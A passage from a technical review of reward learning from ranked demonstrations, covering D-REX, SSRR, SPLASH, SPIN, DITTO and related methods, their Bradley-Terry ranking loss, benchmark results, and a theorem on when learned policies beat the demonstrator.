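Here $c$ sets the height of the drop, $k$ its steepness and direction, $x_0$ the noise level at its middle, and $y_0$ the vertical position. The curve explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% for the relationship that D-REX implies. The MuJoCo tests, with 20 noise levels, are better evidence for the curve's shape than the Atari tests, which used only five. A curve with four parameters can fit five levels closely even if its shape is wrong.

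A user doesn't have the true returns, so SSRR needs a substitute. It starts with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL that produces a reward function as well as a policy. SSRR adds noise to AIRL's policy, scores the noisy trajectories with AIRL's reward, and fits the sigmoid to the scores. It then trains a new reward network $R_\theta$ so that the total reward of each trajectory matches the curve, by minimising

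$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{t} R_\theta(s_t,a_t) - \sigma(\epsilon)\right)^2\right].$$

The learner therefore has a numerical target for each trajectory instead of a set of comparisons. If it trains on a snippet covering a tenth of the trajectory, it uses a tenth of the target.

AIRL's reward is trained to distinguish the demonstrations from the current policy's behaviour, so it may be inaccurate for noisy behaviour that was absent from training. Chen and colleagues therefore also added noise during AIRL training, a variant they call Noisy-AIRL. The method adds no human judgement, because the distances between trajectories come from a reward that AIRL learned from the same demonstrations, smoothed by an assumption about the shape of the curve.

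They tested SSRR and D-REX on three simulated robots, using noisy trajectories from cloning, AIRL and Noisy-AIRL. The table gives the correlation between learned and true returns, averaged over five trials, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Source of noisy trajectories | Reward fitted by | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | D-REX | 0.845 | −0.023 | 0.621 |
| Cloning | SSRR | 0.883 | −0.050 | 0.649 |
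| AIRL | D-REX | 0.895 | 0.797 | 0.335 |
| AIRL | SSRR | 0.917 | 0.813 | 0.615 |
| Noisy-AIRL | D-REX | 0.860 | 0.880 | 0.199 |
| Noisy-AIRL | SSRR | 0.941 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

The original D-REX is in the first row and the full SSRR method is in the last. The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures for D-REX (0.854, 0.797 and 0.621). The 0.797 for Hopper is the result for D-REX with AIRL's trajectories rather than with cloning, and 0.854 is probably a misprint for 0.845.

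On cloned trajectories, the two ways of fitting the reward performed almost equally, and both failed in Hopper. This suggests that the midpoint problem was not D-REX's main weakness there. Better trajectories accounted for most of the improvement in Hopper. The combination of trajectories and fitting method mattered greatly only in Ant, since D-REX's loss did worst on the same trajectories that allowed SSRR to reach 0.970.

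Chen and colleagues also changed Hopper and Ant so that an episode continues after the robot falls. Normally a fall ends the episode, so the return depends almost entirely on how long the robot stays up, and a constant reward of 1 per step would correlate almost perfectly with the true return. The change makes the test harder and more informative, and may partly explain why D-REX did so badly in Hopper.

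The policies followed the same pattern. In HalfCheetah, the demonstrations averaged 1,085 points, policies trained on D-REX's rewards scored 1,619, and those trained on SSRR's scored 2,853. The corresponding scores were 1,130, 1,574 and 3,298 in Hopper, and 1,157, 2,185 and 3,944 in Ant. For both methods, the researchers trained policies on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward, a choice that a user without the true reward could not make.

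Chen and colleagues also taught a physical robot arm to play a topspin stroke in table tennis, using five demonstrations in which a person moved the arm by hand. Uniformly random joint speeds were unsuitable for the arm, so they added between zero and eight smooth disturbances to its movement instead. The trained policy returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations did. The ball's downward acceleration, which also reflects gravity and drag, was 14% higher, and they put the increase in topspin at 40%. These figures come from ten successful strokes. Overall, the policy succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% for AIRL's policy.

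### Making a policy worse without noise

A year later, in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, the same team (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) questioned the use of noise itself. They pointed out that the effect of noise depends on when it occurs. If a robot stands idle for two seconds, for example, random actions during that time matter little. Random behaviour is also far from the worst possible. A simulated cheetah that moves at random stays roughly where it is, but one that runs backwards scores even lower, and noise is unlikely to produce that behaviour.

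Their alternative, S3RR, trains several AIRL policies under increasingly severe restrictions. The first version gives AIRL ten, six, three or one demonstrations. The second shrinks its networks from five layers to one. The third increases the penalty on large network weights, which forces many weights towards zero. The remaining steps are the same as in SSRR. The table gives the correlation between learned and true returns, followed by the true return of the trained policy.

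| How the policies get worse | HalfCheetah correlation | HalfCheetah return | Ant correlation | Ant return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| Smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| Heavier weight penalty | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| Noise (SSRR) | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |

The best demonstrations scored 1,246 in HalfCheetah and 1,559 in Ant. Penalising weights therefore led to a score more than six times that of the best demonstration in HalfCheetah, but all three handicaps failed in Ant. The comparison with noise is only approximate because the SSRR returns match those in the earlier paper, which used different demonstrations.

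A learned reward that correlated highly with the true return did not always produce a good policy. With fewer demonstrations, the HalfCheetah reward correlated with the true return almost as well as SSRR's did, but its policy scored a fifth as much as SSRR's and did worse than the average demonstration.

The assumed order also failed in at least one case. In Ant, AIRL performed well with weight penalties of 1 and 100 but acted at random with a penalty of 10, so a ranking by penalty puts the random policy above a good one. The team concludes that probably no single way of degrading a policy suits every task. S3RR also needs more compute because it trains a separate policy for each level, and the amount grows in proportion to the number of levels.

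### Long games against an opponent

In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) adapted D-REX to a longer task, capture the flag between two teams of two boats, in which a simulated game lasted up to about twelve minutes. One difficulty was training a clone that played well enough to be worth degrading. They had people choose among seven ready-made behaviours, such as "attack", "guard" and "retreat", and cloned these choices. The resulting policy won 99 of 100 games against a programmed opponent, while a clone trained on the individual steering actions from the same 50 demonstrations won two.

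They then added noise to the choice of behaviour at levels of 0.5, 0.67, 0.83 and 1.0, with 100 runs at each level. They left lower noise levels out of training so they could test whether the learned reward would be higher for play better than any in the training data.

D-REX's way of cutting snippets causes problems in such games. For Atari, D-REX always starts the snippet from the cleaner run at the same point as the snippet from the noisier run, or later. This encourages a reward that rises over time, which suits games where the player only gains ground. But when two noisy teams both lose, the rule can pair the end of the cleaner run, when the team is behind, with the start of the noisier run, when the score is still level, and label the end as better. SPLASH avoids this by comparing whole games, keeping one state in every 40.

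SPLASH also uses the score to correct the ranking. It discards any pair in which the noisier team has a higher score or a better result than the cleaner one. It adds a training term that gives the final state of a won game a higher reward than the starting state of either game in the pair, and gives the final state of a lost game a lower reward than those starting states. Another term discourages abrupt changes in reward from moment to moment.

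In plots of learned return against true score, SPLASH's reward followed the score much more closely than D-REX's, including for play better than any in training. During a game, SPLASH's reward rose when the team captured a flag and fell when the opponents did, while D-REX's showed no clear pattern. Removing SPLASH's components one at a time made the reward signal noisier.

However, this improvement requires someone to define the score and what counts as success, and D-REX was designed to work without such human input. The improvement is also only in the reward. Crowley and colleagues did not train a policy on SPLASH's reward, so their work does not show that the reward can produce a policy better than the demonstrators. They tested boats running the cloned policy on the Charles River in Boston, where the boats won one game, lost one and drew one.

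### Inferring skill from who did what

If people of different ability provide the demonstrations, there may be no need to create bad behaviour artificially. *Imitating the Imperfect* criticises D-REX for treating all demonstrations as equally good and then adding noise to create variation, which may not steadily worsen performance in complex tasks. Its own method estimates demonstrators' skill from the demonstrations and a record of who gave each one.

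The method assumes that every demonstrator mixes the same good policy with the same bad one in different proportions. Suppose two demonstrators recorded the same number of actions, and 90% of the first's were good but only 10% of the second's. A good action is then nine times as likely to come from the first demonstrator. A classifier trained to predict who took each action in each state therefore indirectly separates good actions from bad ones. The proportions are unknown, so the program starts with random guesses. It alternates between training the classifier and re-estimating each demonstrator's share of good actions, and it restarts if the estimates are similar for all demonstrators.

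This procedure divides the actions into two groups but can't determine which group is the good one, because swapping the labels fits the data equally well. An expert therefore has to judge a few actions. The researchers used five queries and found that one worked about as well. The expert's answers are the only human judgement of quality in the method, and without them the agent could learn the bad policy. D-REX instead determines which end of its ranking is better by assuming that the demonstrator is better than random.

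The program computes a reward for RL from the estimated probability that an action is good. Unlike D-REX, it keeps updating the scoring model on the agent's own behaviour during training, so that the reward remains useful in states the demonstrators did not visit.

The researchers tested the method with six simulated demonstrators, whose share of good actions ranged from 10% to 90% in one experiment and from 5% to 15% in a harder one. In the harder experiment, the trained policy scored 5,932 in Ant, compared with an average of 1,816 for the demonstrations and 1,473 for behavioural cloning. The policy that supplied the good actions scored 6,766 in Ant, and it outscored the trained policy in all four tasks in both experiments. In HalfCheetah, with the 10% to 90% range, the trained policy also scored below the demonstrations' average (8,751 against 9,989).

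The method therefore recovers good behaviour already in the data and does not extrapolate beyond it. The test data also fitted the method's assumptions exactly, because the researchers created it by mixing two policies, whereas real people make different mistakes from one another. The researchers compared the method with D-REX only in the paper's discussion and did not run D-REX in their experiments.

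### Ranking a person's text above the model's

Language models allow a similar shortcut. A language model is a policy that chooses each piece of text given what came before, and developers often begin by training it to imitate example responses, a form of behavioural cloning. They can then rank the example response above the clone's ordinary output, without degrading the clone or having anyone compare the two.

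Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) built SPIN on this idea in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. They took a model with about seven billion parameters, already trained on a set of example responses, and had it answer 50,000 prompts from that set. They then trained it to prefer the example responses to its own answers, and repeated the process with new answers from the improved model. Its average score on a set of standard tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16, while training it further to imitate the same examples helped little or made it worse.

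SPIN gets more out of the demonstrations, but the model is still trained to match them. Training provably reaches its optimum only when the model's responses have the same distribution as the examples. At that point, comparing the two provides no further information. GAIL stops at the same point for the same reason.

DITTO, introduced by Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, adapts a language model to one person's writing from fewer than ten examples. It ranks the person's examples above the current model's outputs, the current model's outputs above the previous version's, and so on back to the first version, which was trained to imitate the examples.

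In each training batch, 70% of the comparisons pair an example with the current model's output, 20% pair an example with an earlier version's output, and 10% pair outputs from two versions of the model. The last kind assumes that the model improves with each round, and T-REX makes a similar assumption when it ranks a learner's attempts by time. Shaikh and colleagues found that this tended to hold, though they do not guarantee it.

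DITTO doesn't fit a separate reward network. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model so that the preferred text becomes more probable, relative to a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, than the rejected text. The implied reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in every comparison. The constant $\alpha$ controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference, which in DITTO is the initial clone.

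DITTO's win rate on emails, articles and blog posts by particular authors was 11 percentage points higher than ordinary imitation's and 20 points higher than SPIN's. In a study where 16 people supplied edited emails as demonstrations, it beat imitation by 12 points. These tests measure how well a model learns a person's style and task, so a win over another method does not mean the model writes better than the person.

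Shaikh and colleagues argue that DITTO can outperform its demonstrator, and they adapt a theorem from the D-REX paper to say when. But their condition is algebraically equivalent to DITTO having a higher expected reward than the demonstrations, so it can't be used to predict when this will happen. They also define the demonstrator as the policy with the highest expected reward, so no model can do better, except relative to a small and unlucky sample of the demonstrator's work. D-REX also ranks the demonstrator's clone highest, but it doesn't assume that the clone is optimal, so a better policy is possible.

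Later work has returned to learning an explicit reward. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies adversarial IRL to written reasoning. In one experiment, a model produced 16 attempts at each problem, and the learned reward was used to select one. In 26 of 27 settings, this gave more correct answers than choosing an attempt at random. The reward was most useful when there were few attempts. With more attempts, a majority vote became more accurate, and a vote weighted by the reward did best overall.

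*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes PARED, which follows GAIL in rewarding the model for responses that a classifier classifies as demonstrations. A classifier trained only on the initial model would soon reward cues that no longer distinguish the model's responses from demonstrations, so PARED keeps retraining it on recent responses. PARED also penalises the model for moving too far from a fixed reference policy. Together, these steps tie the model to human examples throughout training. D-REX instead fits its reward once, to a clone and noisier versions of it, and RL then maximises that reward without further correction.

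## Fitting a reward function to the ranking

T-REX and D-REX get their rankings from different sources, but they fit the reward the same way. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and training adjusts the network so that the higher-ranked trajectory in each pair has the higher total reward.

### From returns to probabilities

Let $\hat r_\theta(s)$ be the network's reward for state $s$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The predicted return of a trajectory $\tau$ is the sum over its states:

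$$\hat J_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} \hat r_\theta(s).$$

The ranking gives the order of two trajectories but not the distance between them. To fit returns to such data, Brown and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts the scores of two competitors into the probability that one beats the other. The probability that $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$ is

$$P_\theta(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{e^{\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat J_\theta(\tau_i)} + e^{\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\hat J_\theta(\tau_j) - \hat J_\theta(\tau_i)\right)}}.$$

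The model's prediction depends only on the gap between the two returns. Christiano and colleagues, who used the same model to fit their reward, compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Training looks for the weights that minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log P_\theta(\tau_i \prec \tau_j),$$

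where the sum covers every pair in which $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$, and the logarithm is natural. Suppose the network predicts a return of 2 for the worse trajectory and 3 for the better one. The better one then wins with probability $e^3/(e^2+e^3) = 0.731$, and the pair adds $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$ to the loss. Other gaps give these values:

| Better return minus worse return | Probability of the correct order | Loss |
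|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.007 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

Training pushes the two returns apart with a strength equal to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong order. That probability is 0.269 when the returns are in the correct order and differ by 1, and 0.007 when they differ by 5. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which describes a reward model for robots trained with a loss of this kind, counts this as an advantage because training concentrates on pairs whose returns are close or in the wrong order.

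The loss doesn't fix the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward in the example leaves the order unchanged but raises the probability from 0.731 to 0.881. Once a reward function orders every pair correctly, training can keep lowering the loss just by making the rewards larger, so it needs a separate stopping rule. For D-REX's Atari games, Brown and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training pairs and stopped when the loss on those failed to improve six times in a row. Because those pairs came from the same pool of trajectories as the rest, this check can detect a network that memorises particular pairs, but not one that relies on a quirk of the trajectories themselves.

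If the two trajectories are equally long, the loss doesn't fix the reward's zero point either, because adding 1 to the reward of every state raises both returns by the same amount. *Rewarding DINO* cites a classic result that such a shift leaves the best policy unchanged, but this holds only if the agent can't affect how long an episode lasts. If it can, the extra reward per step gives it an incentive to prolong the episode.

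Learning from comparisons can work better than learning from scores, even when the scores are exact. Christiano and colleagues tested this by training the network to predict each clip's true total reward. On simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, where the researchers clipped the rewards to a narrow range, neither method was consistently better. Liang and colleagues found that comparisons helped Robometer distinguish successful from suboptimal attempts even when all its training demonstrations came from experts.

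For tied pairs, Christiano and colleagues and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences* (2021), a tutorial on T-REX and D-REX, set the target probability of each order to one half, so the loss is lowest when the two returns are equal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* argues that ranking methods don't apply when there are no strict preferences, for example when equally good demonstrators specialise in different tasks. The one-half target makes it possible to train on such pairs, but if every pair is tied, a reward of zero everywhere fits the data perfectly.

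A loss can also use more than two trajectories at a time. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) takes one trajectory from each human rating class, sorts them by predicted return, and penalises the mean squared difference between their positions and ratings. If trajectories rated 0, 1 and 2 end up in positions 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(0+1+1)/3 \approx 0.67$. Ordinary sorting provides no useful gradient for training, so the method uses a smoothed version.

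### Classification instead of reinforcement learning

Each ranked pair of trajectories is a training example, labeled with which of the two is better. The program runs every state through the network, adds up the rewards for each trajectory, and uses the two sums as scores for the two possible labels. The loss is the standard one for classifiers, so ordinary software for training image classifiers can fit the reward.

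Classical IRL has to run RL again for each new candidate reward. The ranking loss doesn't involve a policy, so fitting the reward needs no RL and no interaction with the game or robot. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) estimated how much time this saves in a method that fits many alternative rewards instead of one, in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. With standard Bayesian IRL, one candidate would take more than ten hours of RL on a graphics processor. With the ranking loss, an ordinary laptop produced 100,000 candidates in about five minutes, although the earlier layers of the network had already been trained and only the last layer varied.

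The separation also makes it possible to learn entirely from recordings. *TROFI* (2025) ranks some trajectories in a fixed dataset, fits a reward with T-REX's loss, uses that reward to label every state in the dataset, and trains a policy on the labeled data.

However, the repeated RL in classical IRL also provides information, because it compares the demonstrator with policies that nobody demonstrated. Without that comparison, the ranking method performs worse when there are few demonstrations. In small grid worlds with four features, Brown and colleagues gave Bayesian IRL optimal demonstrations and the ranking method the same number of ranked random ones. With two demonstrations, the ranking method's policy fell short of the best possible return by 1.779 on average, compared with 0.044 for Bayesian IRL. With ten, the shortfalls were nearly equal, at 0.019 and 0.020.

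### Cutting trajectories into snippets

T-REX's 12 Atari demonstrations give 66 comparisons, but its reward network has more than 60,000 weights. To get more training examples, Brown and colleagues took short snippets from random places in two trajectories and labelled the snippet from the higher-ranked trajectory as better. They made 6,000 pairs of snippets for most of the Atari games, with 50 to 100 observations in each snippet. For each simulated robot, they made 5,000 pairs of 50-step snippets from trajectories of 1,000 steps. The two snippets in a pair are equally long, so a constant reward per step can't distinguish them.

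The labels are noisy because nobody has judged the individual snippets. Suppose two of the wheeled robot's crossings last 1,000 steps each, one with five knocks and the other with one, scattered at random. A 50-step snippet covers a twentieth of a crossing. In about 74% of snippet pairs, neither snippet contains a knock. In about 21%, only the snippet from the worse crossing does, and in about 4%, only the one from the better crossing does. When only one snippet contains a knock, the label is right more than five times as often as it is wrong, so penalising knocks lowers the total loss. But the 74% of pairs without knocks also carry labels, and the reward function can lower the loss on those by using any other consistent difference between the two crossings, such as the light in the room.

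Christiano and colleagues had less of this noise because people watched the actual clips they compared. They still assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability from $P$ to $0.9P + 0.05$. This limits the loss on a mislabelled pair to $-\log 0.05$, or about 3. T-REX's loss has no such limit, so a mislabelled pair with a gap of 10 between its predicted returns adds about 10 to the loss.

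*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) proposes Soft-TAC, a loss that also levels off because it uses the hyperbolic tangent of the gap. The paper analyses errors whose frequency varies from pair to pair. Snippet labels have errors of this kind, which should be most common between demonstrations of similar quality and rarer between the best and the worst.

### Starting the better snippet no earlier

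For most Atari games, T-REX starts the better trajectory's snippet at the same point as the worse one's or later, a rule that D-REX later adopted. Brown and colleagues found that this worked better than choosing both starting points freely. Without the rule, T-REX might pair the end of a poor game of Breakout, when many bricks are gone, with the start of a good game, when the wall is intact, and label the intact wall as better.

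But the rule adds information that isn't in the ranking. The preferred snippet never starts earlier than the other, so a reward equal to the time elapsed since the start of the episode would never put a pair in the wrong order, even with a shuffled ranking. A network can use this shortcut whenever the screen shows how far the game has advanced, as the missing bricks do in Breakout.

The rule may help explain why T-REX did well in Beam Rider even though the Mechanical Turk workers misordered 37% of the pairs, since misordered pairs still favoured later play. In Enduro, the only game trained without the rule, the workers' errors ruined the result. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because T-REX also used it in Pong, where its score fell sharply with a ranking that was almost 80% correct.

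### Why Enduro needed whole trajectories

Rewards trained on short snippets failed in Enduro, probably because the snippets contained too little evidence of quality, though Brown and colleagues don't explain the failure. Players gain a point for passing a car and lose one when a car passes them. The best demonstration scored 84 points and the average was about 40.

In the later Bayesian study, human recordings of the game lasted 3,325 steps. If T-REX's demonstrations were about as long, the net gain over a snippet of 50 observations would be about 1.3 cars in the best demonstration and 0.6 in an average one. Chance can easily reverse a difference that small, whereas the difference over the whole run is 44 cars.

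The researchers made many pairs from full trajectories by removing up to five frames from the start and keeping one frame in every three to six, varying both numbers. The labels are as accurate as the ranking, but the 2,000 pairs are near-copies of 66 comparisons.

Enduro may not always require full trajectories. Brown and colleagues describe using snippets of 50 to 200 frames for Atari in D-REX and mention no exception. The Enduro policy averaged 248 points, compared with 134 for the best demonstration. D-REX's trajectories ranged from the clone's play down to random play, so the differences in quality were probably easier to detect. The idle runs at the bottom of its ranking may also have mattered, because an Enduro agent can make an episode last indefinitely by doing nothing. When the researchers trained an agent with a reward of 1 for every step, it scored 0.

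### Averaging networks and hiding the score

For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues trained an ensemble of five reward networks on different random snippet pairs and averaged their outputs. Averaging reduces the effect of an error that only one network makes. Because the loss does not determine the scale of the rewards, they first divided each network's output by its standard deviation. Otherwise, a network whose rewards were ten times larger would dominate the average. D-REX used three networks for its robots. However, the networks in an ensemble all learn from the same trajectories, so they can share errors that come from those trajectories.

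Atari games display the score, so a network could learn to rank attempts from the digits alone. Brown and colleagues covered the score and the number of lives in every game, along with other displays that indicate progress, such as the number of enemy ships left in Beam Rider and the car's race position in Enduro. Covering these displays makes the experiments more like a task with no score. It can also hide information the reward should depend on. In Seaquest they covered the oxygen meter, so the reward network can't directly penalise a submarine for running low on air.

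Episode endings can also reveal information about the task. If an episode ends whenever the robot falls, the agent can learn from the ending that falling is bad. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings, so the agent had to learn from the comparisons that it should stay upright.

### Distance or survival

Suppose a robot's task is to travel as far as it can. Each trajectory has two features, the distance travelled $d$ and the time alive $t$, and its return is $w_d d + w_t t$. Three demonstrations, ranked from worst to best, have features $(d,t)$ of $(1,10)$, $(2,20)$ and $(3,30)$. The table shows their returns under three rewards, along with the returns of two policies that nobody demonstrated, an idle one with features $(0,100)$ and a fast one with features $(10,50)$.

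| Return | (1,10) | (2,20) | (3,30) | Idle (0,100) | Fast (10,50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| $t/10$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| $t - 9d$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 100 | −40 |

All three rewards give the demonstrations returns of 1, 2 and 3, so they fit the ranking equally well, each with a loss of 0.753 over the three pairs. But the reward for distance favours the fast policy, the reward for survival favours the idle one, and the last reward penalises distance.

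The reason is that the demonstrations differ only in one direction. The difference between any two of them is $(1,10)$ or $(2,20)$, so the ranking requires only that

$$w_d + 10 w_t > 0.$$

Any change to the weights that leaves $w_d + 10w_t$ the same has no effect on the loss. More demonstrations along the same line, such as $(4,40)$, would add comparisons but wouldn't help to choose between distance and survival.

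One idle trajectory at the bottom of the ranking does help. The worst of the original demonstrations must now beat it:

$$w_d + 10w_t > 100w_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_d > 90w_t.$$

If the weight on time is positive, the weight on distance must be more than 90 times as large. The fast policy now scores higher than the idle one, because that requires only $w_d > 5w_t$. It also scores higher if the weight on time is zero or negative, because the original ranking then requires a large enough positive weight on distance. The enlarged ranking still leaves some ambiguity. Weights of $(1,0)$ and $(100,1)$ both fit it, but $(10,50)$ scores higher than $(9,200)$ under the first pair and lower under the second.

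T-REX compares snippets of equal length, so a reward for survival alone can't explain the ranking. But adding a survival bonus to a reward for distance doesn't change any of the comparisons, so they can't rule it out. That bonus matters during RL, when a policy can collect more of it by prolonging its episodes.

### Where the ranking is silent

A ranking constrains the reward only along directions in which the demonstrations differ. In other directions, the result depends on the network and how it is trained, including choices that seem unimportant. Suppose a program fits the original three demonstrations by gradient descent, starting with both weights at zero. Every step is a multiple of $(1,10)$, so the weight on time ends up ten times the weight on distance, and the idle policy gets a relative score of 1,000 against 510 for the fast policy. If the programmer instead records time in units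 of ten steps, the same demonstrations, with the same ranking, become $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,3)$. The two weights then end up equal, and the fast policy scores higher, 15 to 10.

Such choices are harder to predict with a deep network, and some turn out well. In Space Invaders, T-REX's network gave its highest reward to a frame showing every alien destroyed, which none of the demonstrations had achieved.

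Researchers can also influence what the network learns by training it on additional tasks. Brown and colleagues worried that a network trained only on the ranking loss would overfit to a small number of preferences, so they added tasks such as predicting the next state, inferring the action between two states, and estimating how many steps separate them. Combined training led to better play than the ranking loss alone in three of five games.

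Adding an assumption that demonstrations deserve high rewards doesn't necessarily make the learned reward rank undemonstrated behaviour correctly. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) gives an example with three behaviours, where people prefer C to B and B to A but demonstrate only B and C. The ranking loss gives C a high reward and B a low one. C's high reward already satisfies a second loss, which favours demonstrated behaviour, so that loss does little to lower A's reward. The total loss can be small even though A's reward is higher than B's, so an agent that tries B may return to A. The paper's method, LEOPARD, uses a loss that can be low only if B's reward is also higher than A's.

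Ranking a few more trajectories can be a more direct remedy. In Breakout, the best of the 12 demonstrations scored 32 points, and the ranking did not rule out that only the lower layers of bricks were worth hitting. Under the rewards that Brown and colleagues fitted to this ranking, a policy that never released the ball had an average predicted return of 41.2, while one that scored 41 points had only 13.9. They then added one idle trajectory at the bottom of the ranking and one high-scoring trajectory at the top, and refitted the rewards. The idle policy's predicted return fell to −5.0, and the other policy's rose to 26.3. To make this correction, they had to suspect that the fitted rewards might favor idling, and they needed an idle trajectory to rank.

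## When a ranking is enough to guarantee improvement

Researchers could correct the fitted Breakout rewards only because they suspected that the rewards favored idling. With a mathematical guarantee, they could instead know in advance when a policy trained on a learned reward must outperform the demonstrator. The D-REX paper proves such a guarantee, but checking its conditions requires knowing the true reward.

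### A sufficient condition

Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, $\hat R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The features can be complicated, such as the outputs of a neural network's second-to-last layer. The error in state $s$ is $e(s) = R^*(s) - \hat R(s)$, and $\|e\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest error in any state. As before, $\mu(\pi)$ collects the expected discounted total of each feature under policy $\pi$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward, $\hat\pi$ the learned policy, $J(\pi)$ a policy's expected return under the true reward, and $J_D$ the average return of the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues prove that $\hat\pi$ outperforms the demonstrator if

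$$J(\pi^*) - J_D > \|\mu(\pi^*) - \mu(\hat\pi)\|_\infty + \frac{2\|e\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is how far the demonstrator's return falls below the best possible return. The first term on the right is the largest difference in any single feature total between the best policy and the learned one. The second term is the largest loss of return that errors in the reward can cause.

The proof splits the return that the learned policy loses into a part due to the features and a part due to the errors:

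$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = w \cdot \left[\mu(\pi^*) - \mu(\hat\pi)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t e(s_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t e(s_t)\right].$$

The feature part is at most the largest feature difference, because the weights add up to at most 1. Each expected sum of errors lies between $-\|e\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ and $+\|e\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, because $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, so the two sums differ by at most $2\|e\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$. If the total loss is smaller than the demonstrator's shortfall, the learned policy is closer to the best policy than the demonstrator is. The argument does not involve actions, so it also covers a learner with different controls from the demonstrator's, provided both share the same set of states.

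With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100. A largest reward error of 0.01 can reduce the return by as much as 2, an error of 0.1 by 20, and an error of 0.5 by 100, the whole range. An error of 0.5 can have this effect because a reward of 0.5 in every state is never wrong by more than 0.5, yet contains no information about the task.

Suppose the best policy for crossing the room earns 90 and the person averages 60. Even if the feature term were zero, the theorem would require the learned reward to be within 0.15 of the true reward in every state. If the person averaged 88, the learned reward would have to be within 0.01. A poor demonstrator is easier to beat, but the theorem doesn't imply that poor demonstrations produce an accurate reward. The same proof covers beating the best demonstration if that demonstration's return replaces the average. But one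 lucky attempt can earn more than the best policy earns on average, and then the condition fails no matter how accurate the learned reward is.

### What the condition assumes

The theorem uses the largest error over all states, including those that no demonstration visited. Suppose the learned reward is exact except in one unvisited corner of the room, where the true reward is 0.3 and the learned reward is 0.9. If the robot could otherwise earn 0.8 per step, RL would teach it to stay in the corner, and its return would fall from about 80 to about 30. If the robot could spend only one step in the corner, the same error would reduce its return by at most 0.6. The theorem's bound on the loss is 120 in both cases because it doesn't depend on how long a policy can stay where the reward is wrong. The theorem can therefore fail to guarantee improvement for rewards that would work well in practice.

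Requiring the feature term to be small comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it is small only if the learned policy already behaves much like the best one. The term can also be large for a good policy. For example, if two routes around a table earn almost the same return, a robot that takes the slightly worse one may have very different feature totals from the best policy.

A small change to the proof avoids this problem. The quantity $w \cdot [\mu(\pi^*) - \mu(\hat\pi)]$ is the difference between the two policies' returns under the *learned* reward. It can't exceed $\delta$, the amount by which $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best possible return under that reward. Therefore

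$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \delta + \frac{2\|e\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term now depends only on how well RL maximises the reward it is given. The error in that reward remains, and nobody can measure it without the true reward.

Even defining the error of a reward fitted to a ranking is awkward, because the ranking loss doesn't fix the reward's scale. Doubling a perfect reward would give it a large error but leave the best policy unchanged. *STARC* (2023) defines a family of distances that avoid this. Two rewards are at distance zero exactly when they put all policies in the same order, and the distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case *regret*, the return lost by optimising the wrong reward. Researchers can use these distances in experiments where they know the true reward, but a user who has only a ranking can't compute the distance to it.

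Ranking individual actions correctly is not enough to guarantee improvement either. *Imitating the Imperfect* notes that its reward ranks state-action pairs by their probability of being optimal, but that maximising this reward may still produce a policy that concentrates on a few highly rewarded pairs. A return is a sum of rewards, so their sizes matter as well as their order. The paper's guarantee of recovering the best policy therefore needs a further condition.

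### How comparisons narrow down the reward

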